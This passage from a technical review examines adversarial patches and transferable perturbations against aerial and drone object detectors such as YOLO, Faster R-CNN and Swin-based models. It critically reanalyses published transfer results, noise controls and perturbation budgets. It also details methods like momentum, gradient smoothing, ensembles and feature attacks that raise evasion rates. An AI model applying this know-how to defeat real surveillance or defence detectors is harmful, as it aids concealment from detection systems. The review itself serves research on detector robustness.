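The abstract reports an AP drop of up to 85.48% in the black-box setting. That figure is YOLOv2's AP with noise (94.19%) minus its AP under the YOLOv5x patch (8.71%). The calculation correctly subtracts the effect of noise, but the result is the largest drop among 90 pairings. It also comes from one YOLO version attacking another, and YOLOv2 is the most vulnerable detector in the set. Excluding YOLOv2 as a victim lowers the average AP loss beyond noise from 25 points to 21.

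At the other extreme, the Swin detector kept 79 to 86% AP when patches built on other detectors were placed on the aircraft. Random noise alone reduced it to 89%, so covering part of the aircraft, rather than the adversarial pattern, explains between half and four-fifths of those losses. Even a patch built on Swin itself lowered AP by only 15 points more than noise did.

### Victim or surrogate?

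Lian and colleagues remark that patches transfer less well to more robust victims. In their matrix, AP under transferred patches varies more with the victim than with the detector used to build the patch. Averaged over the nine patches built on other detectors, a victim's AP ranges from 26% for YOLOv2 to 83% for the Swin detector. Averaged over the nine victims other than the detector a patch was built on, AP ranges only from 59% for the YOLOv3 patch to 74% for the YOLOv5n patch.

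In an analysis of variance of the 90 black-box scores for patches on the aircraft, the victim accounts for 81% of the variance, the surrogate for 5%, and particular victim-surrogate pairings for the remaining 14%. For patches beside the aircraft, the shares are 86%, 4% and 10%.

The victim's share changes little under two checks. It is 83% when YOLOv2 is excluded as a victim, a check made because that detector is so weak that it might produce the result by itself. It is 76% after subtracting each victim's noise score, which accounts for some victims being affected more by being covered. The exact percentages would change with another choice of detectors, especially since half of these ten are versions of YOLOv5.

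The choice of surrogate matters most when the victim detector is vulnerable to patches. Depending on the surrogate, Faster R-CNN kept 30 to 69% of its AP and YOLOv2 kept 9 to 66%, while the share kept by the Swin detector varied by only seven percentage points. An attacker facing a robust detector therefore gains little by trying a different surrogate from this set.

Mei and colleagues, from the same research group, extended the benchmark in 2023 to twenty detectors, including RetinaNet, Cascade R-CNN and TOOD. They compared four patch attacks, including the two placements above and a later attack that puts patches in the background. In the digital tests, YOLOv2 was again the easiest to fool, Faster R-CNN and SSD were fairly easy to fool, the YOLOv5 versions resisted well, and the Swin detector was the most resistant. The four attacks had similar effects, except that YOLOv2 withstood patches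 outside the aircraft better than patches on it.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Mei and colleagues reused some results from the group's earlier papers, and every detector they single out in the digital tests was among the original ten. Their tests with ordinary image noise, rain, snow and fog are more informative about the cause. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 performed best in those tests, followed by the Swin detector, and the researchers found no clear difference between one-stage and two-stage designs, or between CNN and transformer backbones. Resistance to transferred patches may therefore depend largely on how well a particular detector has learned its task, and little on its family.

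### What the family adds

Patches transfer somewhat better within a detector family. YOLOv3 and the five YOLOv5 detectors show this best, because the matrix includes patches from both inside and outside their family. Patches built on other YOLO versions lowered the scores of these six victims by an average of 20 points more than noise did, compared with 14 points for patches built on SSD, Faster R-CNN and the Swin detector. Of the 18 pairings between those three surrogates and the six victims, only SSD to YOLOv3 exceeded 20 points.

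Faster R-CNN's AP was 52% on average under the seven YOLO patches, but only about 30% under the patches from SSD and the Swin detector. The usual family labels don't explain this, since SSD is a one-stage detector like YOLO and the Swin detector has a transformer backbone. But Faster R-CNN, SSD and the Swin detector do seem to share software. Lian and colleagues used separate code for each YOLO generation and apparently used MMDetection, a library with many detector designs, for the rest. Similar image preparation or starting weights could make detectors alike in ways that the family labels miss, but nobody has tested this on the ten detectors.

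The appearance of a patch also does not reliably predict which detectors it will fool. Lian and colleagues noticed that patches from the four larger YOLOv5 versions look alike, whereas YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the Swin detector each produce a different style of patch. Even so, the Swin patch fooled Faster R-CNN better than any YOLO patch did.

The Swin patch lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 29.63% and SSD's patch lowered it to 30.98%, both slightly better than the 32.90% from Faster R-CNN's own patch. An attacker with Faster R-CNN's weights could also have used the Swin patch, so the result shows that the optimisation on Faster R-CNN stopped short of the best available patch, not that transfer can outperform full knowledge of the victim. The group later published a score of 29.6% for Faster R-CNN's own patch, which would make it equal to the Swin patch. The optimisation failed more plainly on YOLOv5n,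 where seven of the nine patches from other detectors lowered AP further than its own patch did.

### One run per patch

Lian and colleagues report one score per pairing, without repeated runs, so their results don't directly show how much a second patch from the same surrogate would differ from the first. They did build each patch at two resolutions, 50 by 50 and 150 by 150 pixels, measured before the software scales the pattern to the aircraft. They conclude that resolution makes only a slight difference in most cases, and they use the 50-pixel versions in the main results because simpler patterns should lose less in printing.

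For most pairings between YOLO detectors that is a fair summary. Elsewhere the differences are enormous:

| Patch | Resolution | AP of Faster R-CNN | AP of SSD | AP of Swin detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on YOLOv2 | 50 × 50 | 69% | 48% | 86% |
| Built on YOLOv2 | 150 × 150 | 15% | 11% | 78% |
| Built on Swin detector | 50 × 50 | 30% | 34% | 74% |
| Built on Swin detector | 150 × 150 | 75% | 73% | 86% |

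The YOLOv2 patch is the least effective of the ten against Faster R-CNN at 50 pixels but the most effective at 150 pixels, where it does more damage than Faster R-CNN's own patch does at either resolution. The Swin patch is highly effective against Faster R-CNN at 50 pixels but loses almost all of its effect at 150 pixels, where AP is only 6 points below that for noise.

These reversals undermine any ranking of surrogates from the matrix. Mei and colleagues suggest that a patch trained on a weak detector such as YOLOv2 learns too little to fool stronger ones. The 50-pixel scores fit that idea, but the 150-pixel scores against Faster R-CNN contradict it. The ranking of victims is more reliable because each victim's average covers nine patches. At both resolutions, no patch trained on another detector reduced the Swin detector's performance by much.

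### Patches beside the aircraft

A patch on the ground beside an aircraft is easier to lay out than one on its wings, and it leaves the aircraft free to move. Surprisingly, patches beside the aircraft also transferred better. Across the 90 black-box pairings, AP averaged 60% with the patch beside the aircraft and 66% with the patch on it. Moving the patch off the aircraft strengthened the attack on eight of the ten victim detectors. The exceptions were YOLOv2 and SSD, two of the three detectors most vulnerable to patches on the aircraft.

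The attacker gained most against YOLOv5n, whose average AP under patches from other detectors fell from 80% to 56%, and next most against the Swin detector. Patches from other detectors left the Swin detector with an AP of 58 to 69%, compared with 79 to 86% when the patches were on the aircraft. The patches from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 reduced its AP to about 58%, as did its own patch. The Swin detector may rely on an aircraft's surroundings, which attention lets it take into account over a wide area, or these patches may disturb the image more, whatever their pattern.

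Only a noise control could separate the two explanations, and Lian and colleagues ran none for this placement. An earlier experiment by Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, is a partial substitute. They attacked YOLOv2 on DOTA images and compared each patch with random noise in the same position. Noise beside the aircraft had almost no effect, leaving AP at 99.0%, while the adversarial patch lowered it to 83.3%.

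This reassurance may not hold for the ten-detector matrix. Both teams used the same public YOLOv2 code for DOTA, yet the patch that Lian and colleagues built on YOLOv2 and placed beside the aircraft left an AP of 21%, not 83%. Their patches must have been larger, closer to the aircraft or much better optimised. If they were larger or closer, noise in their place would also have done more harm. Their placement rule centres the patch above the aircraft in the image, at a distance proportional to the aircraft's height, and ignores neighbouring aircraft, so on a crowded apron the patch could land on one of them.

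Adhikari and colleagues also show that the effect of simply covering part of the aircraft grows quickly with patch size. A noise patch with a tenth of the width and height of the aircraft's box left YOLOv2 with an AP of 94.0%, while one with a fifth of the width and height cut it to 52.3%. Adversarial patches of the same sizes gave 37.8% and 5.6%. A noise score from one patch size is therefore a poor guide to the score at another. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) uses the better practice of comparing every victim with its own control of matching size, although its victims are segmentation networks, which label pixels instead of drawing boxes.

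### When the training data differ too

All ten detectors in the matrix were trained on DOTA. In an older study, *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (2021), Lu, Li and colleagues also varied the training data by training YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN separately on DOTA, NWPU VHR-10 and RSOD. They used YOLOv3 to generate all their patches and scaled each patch to the size of the aircraft beneath it.

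They deleted the aircraft from the list of true objects and then adjusted the patch to minimise YOLOv3's ordinary confidence loss. With the aircraft gone from the list, minimising this loss pushes the patch towards a pattern that makes the detector detect nothing. A total-variation term again keeps the pattern smooth.

The table shows what share of the clean AP for aircraft each patch removed, calculated from the AP scores for surrogate and victim detectors trained on the same dataset.

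| Training data | YOLOv3 (white-box) | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 52% | 24% | 25% |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 27% | 30% | 21% |
| RSOD | 22% | 22% | 30% |

In tests by Lu and colleagues, patches reduced the AP of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN by the same share of the clean score, 25% on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that patches transfer better between more similar architectures, but they base this on absolute losses, which averaged 23.8 points for YOLOv5 and 19.0 for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN also had lower clean scores, at 71 to 82% against 91 to 97% for YOLOv5.

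The noise scores in the later matrix still give some support to the conclusion of Lu and colleagues. With random noise, Faster R-CNN lost 19% of its AP, while the YOLOv5 detectors lost only 3 to 5%. If the patches of Lu and colleagues covered a similar area, most of the loss on Faster R-CNN came from what the patches covered, while most of the loss on YOLOv5 came from their pattern. Lu and colleagues ran no noise control, so their own data can't separate the two effects.

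Patches were weaker when the surrogate and victim were trained on different datasets, but this seems to hinder the attacker only modestly. When both models were YOLOv3, these patches had 50 to 77% of the effect of a patch built on the victim itself. When the detector also differed, on average YOLOv5 lost 20% of its clean AP and Faster R-CNN lost 24%, almost as much as when only the detector differed.

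This result applies to similar datasets. DOTA and NWPU VHR-10 both include Google Earth images, and all the objects were aircraft, which look much the same at any airport. Lu and colleagues also took their test images from the detectors' training sets, where detectors usually perform better than on new scenes. Attacking a detector trained on another sensor's images, or on an operator's private collection, would be a harder test.

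### Perturbing parts of each object

Most of this literature concerns aircraft. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 20 classes of DIOR and all 15 of DOTA. However, it uses a different kind of attack, in which the patches are small cells inside each object's bounding box and pixel values may change by at most 10/255. The method divides the box into a grid, blanks one cell at a time and records how much the detector's loss changes. It then perturbs the most influential cells in ten steps, lowering the class confidence and moving the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap their original positions.

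On DIOR, the attack changed about 6% of the pixels and lowered mAP from 88.3% to 47.8% for Faster R-CNN and from 87.3% to 39.6% for RetinaNet, both with ResNet-50 backbones, and from 89.5% to 20.3% for YOLOv4. All these results are white-box, and each perturbation was tested only on the detector it was built for. The study therefore provides no evidence of transfer, although surveys often group it with patch attacks that do transfer.

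Sun and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS with both ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-101 as backbones. In all six comparisons across the two datasets, the detector with the larger backbone lost a smaller share of its mAP. Two detectors with the same head can therefore differ in how well they resist patches, which is another reason not to assign "Faster R-CNN" a single level of resistance.

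### Drone images and newer detectors

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have moved from aircraft in satellite scenes to vehicles in drone images, often using DroneVehicle, a dataset that pairs visible and infrared images. *CDUPatch* (2025) presents a patch that works on both kinds of image at once. A patch built on YOLOv5 had a success rate of 66.7% against YOLOv5 itself, 57.4% against YOLOv3, 54.0% against the two-stage Fast R-CNN and 48.4% against YOLOv8. The patch transferred better to a two-stage detector than to a newer YOLO, so detector family was again a poor predictor of transfer. YOLOv8's lack of anchors may matter more than the fact that it is a YOLO model.

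*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes CamoShift, a patch attack that disrupts the match between the visible and infrared views of an object. The attack targeted YOLOv8 and two detectors designed to combine such views, C2Former and COMO. The scores use the paper's own measure, "Strict-ASR", where higher scores mean a stronger attack.

| Patch built on | Against YOLOv8 | Against C2Former | Against COMO |
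|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 88.9% | 90.6% | 59.3% |
| C2Former | 82.8% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| COMO | 78.4% | 87.0% | – |

The YOLOv8 patch succeeded slightly more often against C2Former than against YOLOv8 itself. The paper interprets the strong transfer as evidence that all these detectors depend on agreement between the two views. This is plausible, and it would limit the result to detectors that use two kinds of image. As in the aircraft experiments, some detectors are easier to fool than others whichever surrogate supplies the patch. Here C2Former is easy to fool and COMO is hard to fool. Three detectors are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern held for a different object class, a different camera platform and newer models.

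C2Former uses a transformer to combine the two views, and the Swin detector in the 2022 matrix uses one as its backbone, so neither is a DETR-type detector. The matrix also does not isolate the effect of the Swin backbone, because Mei and colleagues do not assign the detector to the one-stage or two-stage group, and no detector in the matrix with a CNN backbone is confirmed to have the same head.

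Literature searches found no patch test on a DETR-type detector of overhead images. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) still calls overhead detection "relatively underexplored" as a target for attacks. The closest substitute is *AdvSerial* (2026), which studies patches against pedestrian detectors, including the transformer-based D-DETR, on cameras fixed to street infrastructure.

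Patches built on D-DETR had success rates of 74 to 75% against YOLO detectors, while YOLO patches reached 16 to 62% against D-DETR. In the whole-image results on DOTA, by contrast, the transformer was the weakest surrogate. A patch has to work on many images and can be any colour, so it could exploit different properties of the surrogate than a faint perturbation computed for one image. The pedestrian result is a reason not to assume that DETR-type surrogates are poor for patches.

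*AdvSerial* also contradicts the aircraft experiments on how easily Faster R-CNN is fooled. YOLO patches succeeded against it in only 4 to 30% of cases, making it the hardest detector to attack in that comparison, whereas it was among the easiest in the 2022 matrix. *AdvSerial* attributes the weak transfer to mismatched architectures, but the same mismatch existed with the aerial detectors. Differences in training data, object size or the quality of the individual models are more likely to explain why Faster R-CNN resisted patches better in street scenes than in airfield images.

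## How well do near-invisible perturbations transfer, and what raises the rate?

A faint perturbation can disable the surrogate and still have little effect on other detectors. When Dai and colleagues ran the plain iterated attack on four anchor-free YOLO versions, it removed about 99% of the surrogate's mAP but less than 25% of the mAP of the other versions. Several methods narrow this gap, by an amount that depends on how much distortion the attacker accepts and whether the surrogate and the victim have the same backbone.

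### Why iterated attacks overfit the surrogate

A 640 by 640 pixel colour image has 1.2 million adjustable values, and the attack needs to fool only one network. It can therefore find changes that work only because of that network's particular weights, much as a model trained too long on a small dataset fits the noise in the data.

The choice of loss can also lower the transfer rate. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, shrinks towards zero as the attack proceeds. Attacks that use only the gradient's sign still take full-sized steps, but the direction of those steps becomes less and less reliable. The paper instead lowers the true class's raw score directly, before the network converts scores into probabilities. It tests this on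 networks that classify single objects in aerial images, so the result may not carry over to detectors.

Making an attack stronger against the surrogate does not by itself improve transfer. Dai et al. (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, added a loss term that stretches the longer side of each predicted box and shrinks the shorter one. With a budget of 6/255 and ten steps, the plain attack lowered the mAP of YOLOv4 on NWPU VHR-10 from 89.5% to 3.1%, a 97% reduction, and adding the new term lowered it to 0.8%. The real gain is probably smaller, because they chose the weights of the loss terms on the test images, and with other weights the plain attack lowered mAP to 2.4%. The new term also weakened the attack on crowded objects, raising AP for vehicles from 0.3% to 2.2%, apparently because the deformed boxes overlapped neighbouring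 vehicles. All the tests were white-box, so they did not measure transfer.

### Momentum, smoothing and varied inputs

Momentum keeps the attack from changing direction with every new gradient. The attack adds each gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total and follows the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{*}_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^{*}_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

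The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old running total carries over to each step. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, −1 and 2. The plain attack moves the pixel up, down, down and up, so it ends where it began. With $\mu = 1$ the running totals are 3, 2, 1 and 3, so the pixel moves up four times. The hope is that the persistent direction reflects something other networks share, while the reversals are specific to the surrogate. The exact amount of momentum seems unimportant. Dai and colleagues varied $\mu$ from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average transfer rate changed by less than half a percentage point. They did not try $\mu = 0$, which removes momentum, so their test doesn't measure what momentum contributes.

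Translation-invariant smoothing blurs the gradient before each step:

$$x^{*}_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(W * \nabla_x L(x^{*}_t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $W$ is a small grid of weights and $*$ means convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The convolution is meant to produce a perturbation that works wherever the object lies in the frame. An attacker could also do this by averaging the gradients from many shifted copies of the image, but that requires one pass through the network for each shift. Because a CNN responds in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted image, averaging shifted copies of a single gradient gives almost the same result, and the convolution does this in one pass. The method suits overhead images, where an object's position in the frame depends on how the operator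 cuts the scene.

Attackers can also vary the input during optimization. At each step, the attacker randomly rotates, rescales or blurs the image and computes the gradient on the result, which favors perturbations that don't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Liu, Wang and colleagues also blend in regions from other images to vary the background.

Varying the inputs, for example by random rotation, resizing and blur, can matter more than any other choice. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, tested this on 2,000 everyday photographs with eight detectors, a budget of 5/255 and 200 steps. Their perturbations, built on Faster R-CNN, removed 94% of the average mAP of the other seven detectors. With none of these three variations, they removed 69%. Dropping only one lowered the result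 by less than four percentage points.

### Several surrogates

An attacker with several detectors can attack them in parallel, by adding up their losses and following the combined gradient. A simple model shows what this gains. Suppose each detector's gradient consists of a common part of length $\kappa$ and a private part of length $\nu$, and that the private parts are at right angles to the common part and to each other. The average gradient of $K$ surrogates then makes an angle $\theta$ with the victim's gradient, where

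$$\cos\theta = \frac{\kappa^2}{\sqrt{(\kappa^2 + \nu^2/K)(\kappa^2 + \nu^2)}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ and $\nu = 3$, the cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.16 for three and at most 0.32 however many are used. The victim's private part causes this limit. Surrogates from one family also share peculiarities that a victim from another family lacks, and averaging doesn't remove them.

The alternative is to attack the surrogates in sequence, starting each attack from the previous attack's output. This needs only one network in memory at a time, but under a fixed budget a later attack can undo changes made by an earlier one.

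Li, Xu and colleagues combined perturbations built on three versions of Faster R-CNN, with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 backbones. On COCO, the average success rate against four other detectors rose from 63% to 80%. But all four had a ResNet-101 or ResNeXt-101 backbone, so part of the gain may come from including a surrogate with the same type of backbone as the victim.

A second experiment avoids part of that problem. Perturbations built on Faster R-CNN removed 57% of Deformable DETR's mAP, and those built on TOOD removed 60%. Combining them removed 85%, although neither surrogate was a transformer. Li, Xu and colleagues do not report how much more the combined perturbations distorted the images. Their figures for the same experiment on DOTA repeat other rows of their table, so they cannot be used to judge transfer on overhead images.

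### Attacking features instead of outputs

Detectors differ most in their heads. An attack on the final output has to backpropagate through the surrogate's head, but an attack on intermediate features avoids this by disrupting the backbone's feature maps directly.

Ding and colleagues maximise the following loss:

$$L = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \left(F_{ij}(T(x^{*})) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\right)^2$$

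$F_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of the $N_i$ feature values at stage $i$ of the backbone, $T$ is the random transformation and $k$ is 3. The attack thus pushes the features away from three times their clean values. Where an object produces a strong response, the easiest way to get further from that reference is to weaken the response. Just outside the object, the reference is close to zero, so the attack strengthens the features there. The surrogate then often reports scattered false boxes around the object.

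Ding and colleagues compared the feature attack with TOG, which attacks the detector's output by raising its training loss. They gave TOG momentum and varied inputs as well. With YOLOv3 as surrogate, TOG removed 41% of the other detectors' average mAP and the feature attack removed 81%. With Faster R-CNN as surrogate, TOG removed 79% and the feature attack removed 94%.

But attacking features does not by itself ensure better transfer. FDA, an older feature attack, transferred better than TOG from three of the four surrogates. From the fourth, Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, it removed only 29% of the other detectors' mAP, while TOG removed 80%. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, the new feature attack without varied inputs also transferred less well than TOG with varied inputs.

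### AdvYOLO: one surrogate in place of three

Running several surrogate models on overhead images takes a lot of compute, because detecting small objects requires large inputs. With AdvYOLO, Dai and colleagues try to get the benefit of an ensemble from one network. They found that the overall layout hardly changed from YOLOv5 to YOLOv12, but the convolutional blocks did. YOLOv5 uses C3 blocks, YOLOv8 uses C2f and YOLOv11 uses C3k2.

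AdvYOLO keeps the common layout and runs all three blocks side by side wherever a normal YOLO has one. It merges their outputs in one of three ways: a weighted sum, a 1×1 convolution over the stacked outputs, or a weighted sum followed by a 3×3 convolution. The 1×1 convolution gave the best average transfer.

The attack combines momentum and translation-invariant smoothing with a new box loss. A detector's clean-up step discards most candidate boxes along with their gradients, so Dai and colleagues instead compare every candidate with every true box and add up the losses. They also add random false objects to the labels, because an image without objects can otherwise give zero loss and therefore no perturbation.

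AdvYOLO's perturbations were tested on seven independently trained victims: YOLOv5su, YOLOv5mu, YOLOv8s, YOLOv9s, YOLOv11s, YOLOv11m and YOLOv12s. With a budget of 20/255 and 25 steps, the average transfer rate was 67.53% on NWPU VHR-10 and 90.71% on the ship dataset HRSC2016. This was about 20% higher than the best attack with a single ordinary surrogate, and within one percentage point of parallel and sequential ensemble attacks that used YOLOv5su, YOLOv8s and YOLOv11s as surrogates. Those three models are also among the victims. If the ensemble averages include them, those averages are partly white-box, and the comparison understates how well AdvYOLO transfers relative to the ensembles.

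With AdvYOLO, each image took 0.64 seconds, about 14.5% less than with the ensembles. AdvYOLO has about 3.2 million fewer parameters than the three related models combined, though it uses more arithmetic operations per image.

YOLOv5su was the hardest victim model to fool. The medium-sized YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 were easier to fool than the small versions, so a larger and more accurate detector isn't necessarily safer. Dai and colleagues suspect that redundant capacity or insufficient training is the reason, but say that one dataset isn't enough to establish the cause.

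Every victim is a YOLO, so the rates are weak evidence about other detector families. Six of the seven contain one of the blocks built into the surrogate, including YOLOv12s, which uses C3k2 alongside its attention blocks. Only YOLOv9s has none of them, and it still shares the surrogate's general layout and anchor-free head. In the same study, perturbations transferred poorly between two versions of YOLOv5s, one with an anchor-based head and the other with an anchor-free head. If changing the head can block transfer within YOLOv5, a rate of 67.53% among anchor-free YOLOs does not reliably predict the rate against Faster R-CNN or DETR. Dai and colleagues cite a best result of 83.7% against RetinaNet from their earlier work with YOLO surrogates, so transfer outside the family is possible, but that is the maximum from a different attack, and the AdvYOLO results include no test on a non-YOLO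 detector.

### What a larger budget buys

The transfer rate of AdvYOLO on NWPU VHR-10 depends strongly on the budget:

| Budget | Average transfer rate | Success against YOLOv5su |
|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 37.80% | 33.02% |
| 20/255 | 67.65% | 60.32% |
| 30/255 | 82.40% | 79.05% |

Doubling the perturbation budget from 10 to 20 raises the transfer rate by 30 percentage points, more than the 20% gap between AdvYOLO and the best attack that uses an ordinary surrogate. Comparing two attack methods at different budgets could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

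The last row is inconsistent with an attack of 25 steps of 1/255, which cannot move a pixel by more than 25 levels. Budgets of 25 and 30 should therefore give identical images, yet image quality fell further between the two, so Dai and colleagues must also have changed the size or number of the steps. In a second experiment, the number of steps also affects how much of the budget the attack can use. The transfer rate rose steeply between 10 and 27 steps, but 10 steps can use only half of a 20/255 budget, so some of that rise comes from larger perturbations.

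The perturbations are hardly "near-invisible" at these budgets. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the local patterns of two images and is 1 when they are identical. It was 0.62 at a budget of 10/255, about 0.5 at best at 20/255, and 0.44 at 30/255. Dai and colleagues accept values as low as 0.4, arguing that terrain and uneven sunlight complicate overhead backgrounds and make disturbances harder to spot. This may be true of forest, but less so of a runway or open water.

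White-box attacks work with much smaller perturbations. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, PGD with a budget of 2/255 lowered the mAP of Oriented R-CNN on DOTA from 83.3 to 30.3, and 4/255 lowered it to 15.1.

### Seven rotated-box detectors

*FFA* (2024) applies a feature attack to overhead detectors that predict rotated boxes. It targets the objects that the surrogate detects with a score above 0.75. The researchers overlay ten training images to make a background image in which no object is recognisable. Over 50 steps, the attack changes the pixels inside each object's box so that their early backbone features resemble those of the background image at the same place. Two further loss terms have a tenth of the weight. One pushes the predicted label towards "background" and the box away from its true position, and the other penalises the size of the perturbation, which has no fixed limit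 per pixel.

The researchers tested seven detectors on 1,500 DOTA images. The table converts their mAP scores into attack success rates. The first four detectors have two stages and the last three have one. (RoI Transformer is a two-stage CNN detector; the name refers to a geometric transformation of regions.)

| Surrogate | Oriented R-CNN | Gliding Vertex | RoI Transformer | ReDet | S²A-Net | Rotated RetinaNet | Rotated FCOS |
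|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | – | 82% | 78% | 64% | 75% | 76% | 74% |
| Gliding Vertex | 68% | – | 65% | 37% | 64% | 67% | 61% |
| RoI Transformer | 62% | 68% | – | 34% | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| ReDet | 40% | 37% | 39% | – | 34% | 24% | 28% |
| S²A-Net | 53% | 52% | 45% | 34% | – | 45% | 38% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 41% | 42% | 48% | 46% | 37% | – | 47% |
| Rotated FCOS | 58% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 53% | 41% | – |

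Perturbations transferred about as often when the surrogate and victim detectors had the same number of stages (52% average success rate) as when one had a single stage and the other had two (53%).

The choice of surrogate affected transfer far more than the choice of victim, whereas the patch experiments on aircraft found the reverse. Average success ranged from 34% to 75% across surrogates, but only from 44% to 55% across victims. Success may have varied less across victims because all seven detectors came from one software library and, according to the paper, had a ResNet-50 backbone.

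Differences in distortion don't explain why some surrogates are better. TOG attacks on Oriented R-CNN and ReDet produced almost the same visible distortion, but the other detectors kept an average mAP of 30 on the images made with Oriented R-CNN and 63 on those made with ReDet.

ReDet, the exception, was designed so that its features rotate with the object, and its standard version uses a ResNet-50 rebuilt for that purpose. A ReDet backbone listed as "ResNet-50" may therefore differ from an ordinary ResNet-50.

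The feature term's contribution is less clear. Averaged over the 42 pairings, FFA left the victims with an mAP of 38.9, compared with 42.3 for LGP (the output attack of Li, Xu and colleagues) and 47.5 for TOG. The lead over LGP is small, and FFA distorted the images more with every surrogate. The lead over TOG is more convincing because FFA distorted the images less with six of the seven surrogates. The researchers removed parts of the loss one at a time only in white-box tests, so their results don't show which part improves transfer.

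The researchers also tried to make detectors report a chosen wrong class, using images from UCAS-AOD, a dataset of aircraft and cars. With Oriented R-CNN as surrogate, perturbations meant to turn aircraft into basketball courts cut the other detectors' mAP by 49 to 62%, while those meant to turn cars into running tracks cut it by only 17 to 25%. The researchers attribute the gap to more accurate detection of aircraft. Size could also matter, since the attack can alter only the object's pixels and a car has few of them.

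### Same head, different backbone

In *CamoNet*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attacked four detectors trained on DOTA, two of which differ only in their backbone. Their camouflage network lowers the confidence of every predicted box towards zero and changes the image only inside those boxes. It begins with a few steps that push the detector's output in a random direction, so that runs start from varied outputs. Once the surrogate detects nothing, the method erases the less important changes and keeps those where the gradient is unusually large.

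The success rates below again come from the published mAP scores.

| Surrogate | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin | RTMDet, CSPNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | – | 87% | 47% | 41% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 68% | – | 31% | 34% |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 35% | 34% | – | 29% |
| RTMDet, CSPNeXt | 35% | 35% | 36% | – |

Perturbations built on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone removed 68% of RetinaNet's mAP, even though the two detectors have different heads, but only 31% of the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone. Both victims were tested on the same attacked images, so perturbation size cannot explain the difference. Perturbations built on RetinaNet removed 87% of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's mAP, but this is weaker evidence of transferability because they contained nearly four times as much squared error.

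*CamoNet* also tested erasing part of the perturbation. Keeping only the pixels that exceeded a fixed threshold did not change the white-box result, but mAP on the three other detectors recovered by 4 to 7 points. Changes that are unnecessary against the surrogate can therefore still help against other detectors. A threshold that adapted to each box avoided this loss of transfer.

More recent work on natural images also found that perturbations transfer better between models with similar backbones. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), they transfer between models with the same backbone even when one detects objects and the other segments the image. Transfer is weaker between two Faster R-CNNs, or two RetinaNets, with different backbones. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern when they used TOG on VFNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50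 backbone. The attack reduced mAP by 73 to 93% for victims with ResNet backbones and by 43 to 46% for victims with other backbones. The 93% reduction was for DETR, whose head has little in common with VFNet's.

A shared backbone helps the attacker a great deal, but not always. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) reports very low transfer from Faster R-CNN to two versions of SSD, although all three had the same VGG-16 backbone. The two YOLOv5s versions with different heads are another exception. The head a backbone is trained with can change what the backbone learns.

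Better attacks also reduce the drop in transfer when the victim has a different backbone. When Ding and colleagues replaced TOG with their feature attack, the success rates of VFNet perturbations against the three victims without ResNet backbones rose from 43–46% to 83–88%, still at 5/255. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on overhead images. The result is also hard to reconcile with *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which reports that attacks built on surrogates leave DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone "largely intact". The attacks that paper compares have different budgets and numbers of steps, and weaker settings may explain the disagreement.

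### Where budgets make comparison unsafe

The four main attacks differ in almost everything that affects a success rate:

| Attack | Images | Limit per pixel | Area changed | IoU threshold for mAP | Success on other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvYOLO | NWPU VHR-10 | 20/255 | Whole image | 0.50 to 0.95 | 68% on average, YOLO only |
| FFA | DOTA | None | Object boxes | 0.5 | 24 to 82% |
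| Camouflage network | DOTA | None stated | Object boxes | 0.5 | 68 to 87% with the same backbone, 29 to 47% with another |
| Ding and colleagues' feature attack | Photographs | 5/255 | Whole image | 0.50 to 0.95 | 81 to 94% on average, by surrogate |

The results do not show that AdvYOLO transfers better within the YOLO family than the camouflage network does between backbones, because AdvYOLO is allowed to change every pixel by up to 20 levels and its stricter mAP also counts slightly misplaced boxes as detector failures.

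Image-quality scores don't put the attacks on a common scale either. The usual one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for smaller changes:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

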